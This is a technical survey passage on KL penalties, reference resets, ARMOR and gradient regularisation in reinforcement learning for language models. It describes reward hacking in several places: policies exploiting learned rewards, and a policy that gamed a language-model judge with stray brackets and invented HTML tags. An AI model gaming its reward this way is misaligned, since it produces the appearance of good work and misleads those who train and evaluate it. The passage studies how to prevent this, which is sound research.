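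An ordinary reward head doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so a pessimistic correction has to get that estimate elsewhere. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting a distribution of scores r and replacing it with the single score −β ln (average of e^(−r/β)). For the earlier ensemble scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.8, the mean is 1.60, but this formula gives 1.25 at β = 1 and 1.02 at β = 0.1. The response that all five models scored at 1.4 keeps that score and now ranks higher. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. Like an ensemble, this method can't correct an error that every score shares.

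### Which results apply to a scalar reward head

Scores from a scalar head on a transformer can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length and the scores therefore have a maximum. Most transformers also rescale the final hidden state to a roughly fixed length, which is about 36 for a state with 1,280 entries and scaling factors of one. If the head's weight vector has a length of one, close to what Hong and colleagues measured, no score can exceed about 36 plus the bias. This rules out a score of 1,000, but if typical scores vary by about 1, training would favor a rare response scoring 30 just as strongly. The important quantity in practice is therefore the probability of the most overrated text.

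| Result | What it assumes | How well this fits a scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: any score at almost no KL divergence | a heavy tail on reference text, with a finite average | not literally; two reward models appeared to have light tails |
| Kwa and colleagues: quality grows as β falls | light tails, errors independent of quality, quality without an upper limit | poorly, since measured quality eventually falls |
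| Cohen and colleagues: an imitator permits inhuman behaviour | an ideal imitator, a simple new event, a policy able to find near-maximal reward | by analogy only; it concerns the reference model, whatever the reward |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues: χPO's guarantee | Bradley–Terry choices between reference responses, bounded rewards, a network able to express the optimum | partly; rewards are bounded, but χPO has no separate head |
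| Laidlaw and colleagues: lower limit on the true gain | a known correlation on reference text | directly, if new human labels are used to estimate the correlation |
| Wang and colleagues: smallest worst-case regret | a known limit on total error for each prompt, a fully flexible policy | approximately; they set the limit using a stronger reward model |

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound fits a scalar head best, but it is useful only at small KL divergences. The χ² divergence, defined without the factor of ½, is always at least e^KL − 1, which is 6.4 at 2 nats. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward must then rise by at least 1.1 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any gain in true reward. The minimum rise is 8.7 standard deviations at 6 nats and 65 at 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues trained their style policies to 6 and 10 nats, where such a guarantee would have no practical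 use.

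## Training with a moving reference, a weaker penalty or none

Since 2025, many developers have trained reasoning models with no KL penalty. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and a program can often check the answer against a known solution. Researchers who train on learned rewards have more often kept a penalty and updated its reference model during training, or looked for an alternative to the penalty.

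### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They avoided a learned reward because policies tend to exploit one. Omitting the reward head also meant there was no learned score that could become unreliable as the policy began producing unfamiliar text. A checker can still parse an answer incorrectly, so they used a language model to rewrite the problems to have whole-number answers. For example, a problem whose answer was (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c.

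The paper's reason for removing the penalty is that a policy learning to reason at length can move far from the initial model, so the restriction is unnecessary. This argument is incomplete, because the penalty restricts a policy more the further it moves. Removing the penalty is safe only if moving far does no harm, which depends on the reward.

Long responses also make the penalty larger. Log ratios add up over tokens, so a policy that differs from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 100 nats over a 10,000-token answer. With β = 0.05, including the penalty in the reward would subtract 5 points, while a correct answer earns only 1. Huang, Wu and colleagues explain in *ARMOR* (2026) that reasoning recipes often put the penalty in the loss to avoid punishing length. GRPO's loss averages the penalty over a response's tokens.

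Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with PPO and a reward of 1 or 0, and tried combinations of a KL penalty in the reward and in the loss. With neither penalty, training was most stable and the average score on three mathematics and science tests was highest. They add that both penalties slowed training, used compute and needed tuning. The reference model also takes up about 64 gigabytes of memory for a 32-billion-parameter policy.

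DAPO provides weaker evidence because the paper does not report the separate effect of removing the penalty. DAPO reached 50% accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO, but the paper attributes that gain to five other changes.

Both recipes still limit individual updates, but not how far the policy can move overall. DAPO keeps PPO's clipping but raises its upper limit from 20% to 28%, and Hu and colleagues make only one policy update per batch.

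### Which developers still use one

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls removing the KL term "a common practice" and cites GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from 2025, as another example. It says that removing the term caused neither overoptimisation nor instability. The report gives no figures to support this, but Olmo 3 was trained with checkable rewards on general tasks as well as mathematics.

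Other developers kept the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues name Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a large model trained with a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, reports that Moonshot's earlier recipe used the k2 estimate of the KL divergence. It also describes REINFORCE++, an algorithm whose reward includes a KL penalty for each token. The survey's formula for DAPO includes a KL term as well, although the DAPO paper leaves it out. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with a penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.001, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues.

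When training DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each domain and found that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. This makes sense when one training run mixes different kinds of reward. A single β strong enough to keep the model from exploiting a learned reward on open-ended chat may needlessly slow progress on mathematics problems that a program can check.

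Researchers were still leaving the penalty out in late 2026. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), a September paper on choosing which problems to train on, used rule-based rewards and no KL term for every method it compared. It is harder to establish how companies train models whose weights they keep private. The DAPO researchers complained in 2025 that the published accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 concealed key training details. Most of the recipes described here come from developers who release their weights, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI do.

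### Penalties in long training runs

Long training can reduce accuracy on new problems even when a program checks the answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and found that the reward on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then fell. The checker applied the same standard to both sets of problems, so a faulty score does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that the policy had settled on shortcuts that worked only on the training problems.

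They then tried to prevent the decline with a KL penalty. They used the policy's best checkpoint, saved just before accuracy fell, as both the starting point and the reference model. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall. At β = 1, it prevented the fall but also stopped accuracy from improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

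Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the policy's loss of reference-model behaviors to the direction of the penalty. The reverse KL penalizes the policy only lightly when it stops doing something the reference model does. If the reference model uses ten methods equally often, and the policy drops one and uses the other nine equally often, the reverse KL is only 0.105 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. In their runs, a larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL.

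The direction of the KL probably doesn't fully explain the problem, because penalties in both directions seem to have failed in this setting. Their main runs used k3 in the loss, which Tang and Munos showed has the gradient of a forward KL for each token. Runs with k2, which follows the reverse KL, had the same problem.

ARMOR replaces the KL penalty with examples. For each problem, it adds one correct response from the reference model, called an anchor sample, to a group of responses from the current policy. Each update then also reinforces a solution that the reference model could find. ARMOR uses only correct anchors because training against incorrect ones would push the policy away from the reference model.

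ARMOR also changes the ratio q that PPO clips, by mixing the reference model's probability into both halves:

q = [α π_new + (1 − α) π_ref] / [α π_old + (1 − α) π_ref]

Suppose a token in a correct response has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.3 under the reference model. With a 20% limit, ordinary clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability beyond 0.012. With α = 0.8, the mixed ratio moves that threshold to 0.027. The policy can therefore more quickly recover behavior that was common in the reference model, while the limit stays almost the same for tokens the reference model rarely used.

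Training the 7-billion-parameter model for another 200 steps with ARMOR, starting from the best DAPO checkpoint, raised its average on three competition tests from 40.6% to 45.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 45.6% to 54.3% in 220 steps. These averages somewhat overstate the gains because the researchers chose the checkpoints by their accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the three tests. On AIME 2025, the gains were 2.9 and 6.4 points. With a different base algorithm, QAE, the average gain was only 1.7 points, and scores on two general tests fell by 1 to 2 points.

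ARMOR combines anchor samples with a mixed ratio. Anchor samples alone prevented the collapse but led to a lower peak accuracy than the full method. With only the mixed ratio, accuracy peaked higher than DAPO's and then collapsed. Replacing the reference model with the current policy every 80, 120 or 160 steps also gave better results than keeping it fixed.

### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This brings the KL divergence back to zero, so the policy can move again with little penalty. Ackermann and colleagues credit the method to Liu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 because the KL term eventually outweighed the reward in long reasoning runs.

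The formula for the optimal policy shows what resets do in theory. The first round of training aims at a policy proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If training reaches it and that policy becomes the new reference model, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the target is proportional to:

π_ref × exp(r/β) × … × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(kr/β) = π_ref × exp(r/(β/k))

The optimum after k rounds at weight β, with the reference reset to the current model between rounds, is the same as the optimum for a single run at weight β/k. In the earlier example with three responses, two rounds at β = 1 give the same probabilities as a single run at β = 0.5. Resets therefore don't make the final target any safer than a weak penalty does, and each further reset moves the target closer to the highest-scoring response.

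The blended reference of He and colleagues limits the total weight the reward can gain over repeated rounds. It multiplies the original model's probability, raised to the power α, by the current policy's, raised to the power 1 − α, and rescales the result. If each round reaches its optimum, training converges to the optimum for a penalty weight of αβ with the original model as the reference. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the total weight on the reward is 1 after the first round, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.5. With α = 0, the reference is simply reset to the current policy after every round, and the total weight has no limit.

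Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets are equivalent to a smaller β. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with a learned reward, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the comparisons and evaluate the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than a reference summary.

| Policy | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
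|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none of the fixed β values tested worked as well as resets. At step 1,200, a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps had a similar proxy reward to a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts, but its gold reward was significantly higher. Keeping the original reference model and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in later rounds also worked less well than resets.

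How a model reaches a given proxy reward can therefore affect its real quality. This qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works only like early stopping, since they tested a fixed reference model. But the comparison with a smaller β is not exact. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, and the formula for resets assumes a reverse KL penalty. With a forward KL penalty, the best of the three responses would have a probability of 0.907 after two rounds at β = 1, and 0.837 after one run at β = 0.5.

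### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they give training time to settle on a flat optimum, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the score. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell. Resets helped only if training continued after the reward stopped rising. Rounds of 400 steps worked better than shorter ones, but the researchers mostly used 200 to save compute.

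Gradient regularisation aims for flat optima directly. Instead of a KL penalty, the objective has a penalty on the squared length of its own gradient:

average score − γ × ‖gradient of the average score‖²

Suppose two peaks have the same height, and the score is 1 − 50x² near the sharp one and 1 − ½x² near the flat one, where x is the distance from the top. At x = 0.1, the squared slopes are 100 and 0.01. With γ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1 near the sharp peak and 0.00001 near the flat one.

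The link to reward accuracy rests on an assumption that responses with nearly the same meaning deserve nearly the same score. At a sharp optimum, the policy is more likely to produce pairs of similar responses to which the reward model gives very different scores, and at least one score in each such pair must be wrong. If a fraction P of pairs have scores more than K apart when their true rewards differ by at most D, the reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least:

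2 × [σ(K) − σ(D)]² × P

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. The proof connecting flat optima to a small P assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't strictly cover text. The assumption about similar responses also fails in mathematics and code, where one wrong digit or letter can make an answer worthless. A reward model might also overrate a broad, flat region of responses, and gradient regularisation wouldn't help avoid it.

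To apply the penalty, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients measures how quickly the gradient is changing. The method needs no reference model. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so total time rose by about 1%.

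In an experiment with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that strong gradient regularisation lowered the proxy reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its level at the start of training. Neither a KL penalty nor resets did so. The proxy's weights had not changed, so the policy must have moved to text that the proxy scored more accurately.

### Learned rewards, rules and judges

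Ackermann and colleagues also compared no penalty, a KL penalty and gradient regularisation under three kinds of reward. The first was learned from comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1 Nano, which later judged the policies' answers to general instructions. The other two scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One used a rule to check the answer, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that received the correct solution and rated the policy's answer from 1 to 5. Both included points for correct formatting. The table gives win rates for the learned reward and the percentage of correct answers for the other two.

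| Reward | Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
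| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With a learned reward, removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate at every policy size, and without the penalty the smallest policy gained nothing from reinforcement learning. Resets did less well here than on Reddit summaries, beating the fixed KL penalty at only one of the three sizes. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three random seeds, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, but with the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

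The KL penalty had the opposite effect with rule-based rewards. It lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger policy's score. This supports the developers who dropped the penalty, but the researchers did not tune the penalty coefficient β for the mathematics experiments, and a value below 0.05 might have lowered the score less.

Training on a rule can still favour the wrong things. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the reward included points for words such as "First" and for numbered lists. In categories where the original model was right less than 20% of the time, accuracy without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps and then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest problems rose slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy in the hard categories reached 16.2%.

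The judge was the easiest reward to exploit. Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to get high ratings by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and it ended with 1.9% of its answers correct, far below where it started. The KL penalty prevented this. Training can therefore need a safeguard against exploitation even when the task has a definite right answer and the judge has been given it. A stronger judge would presumably be harder to exploit, and gradient regularisation with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge worked about as well as no regularisation with a 4-billion-parameter one.

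### Staying close to avoid forgetting

A policy can lose old skills as it learns a new task, whether or not its reward is accurate. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, one task at a time, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model was then tested on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, it lost much less of its other ability with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

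With both methods, forgetting tracked the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from an image network small enough for the researchers to train fully many times. They trained it to classify digits and clothing, then to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

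The researchers also ran a more direct test on the image network. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so they could choose the correct labelling closest in KL divergence to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to cause less forgetting because it reaches a solution close to the original network, and supervised training can do as well when its labels lead to an equally close solution.

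Reinforcement learning tends to keep a policy close to its starting model because it learns from responses the policy already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with rewards of 1 and 0, training without a penalty reaches whichever always-correct policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. If the starting model is right half the time, that KL is only 0.69 nats. Training with a penalty leads to the same policy in the limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. Real runs can end further away. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, policies converged on a single number although two were equally correct.

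*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence and the drop on other tasks had a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. GRPO again diverged less and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but some models with a larger divergence forgot less than others with a smaller one. The KL estimates came from only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

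These results are a reason to keep the policy close to its starting model, but they don't show that a KL penalty is needed to do so. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs. Hu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without one, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 83.3% to 84.9%. InstructGPT's performance on public benchmarks fell even with a KL penalty.
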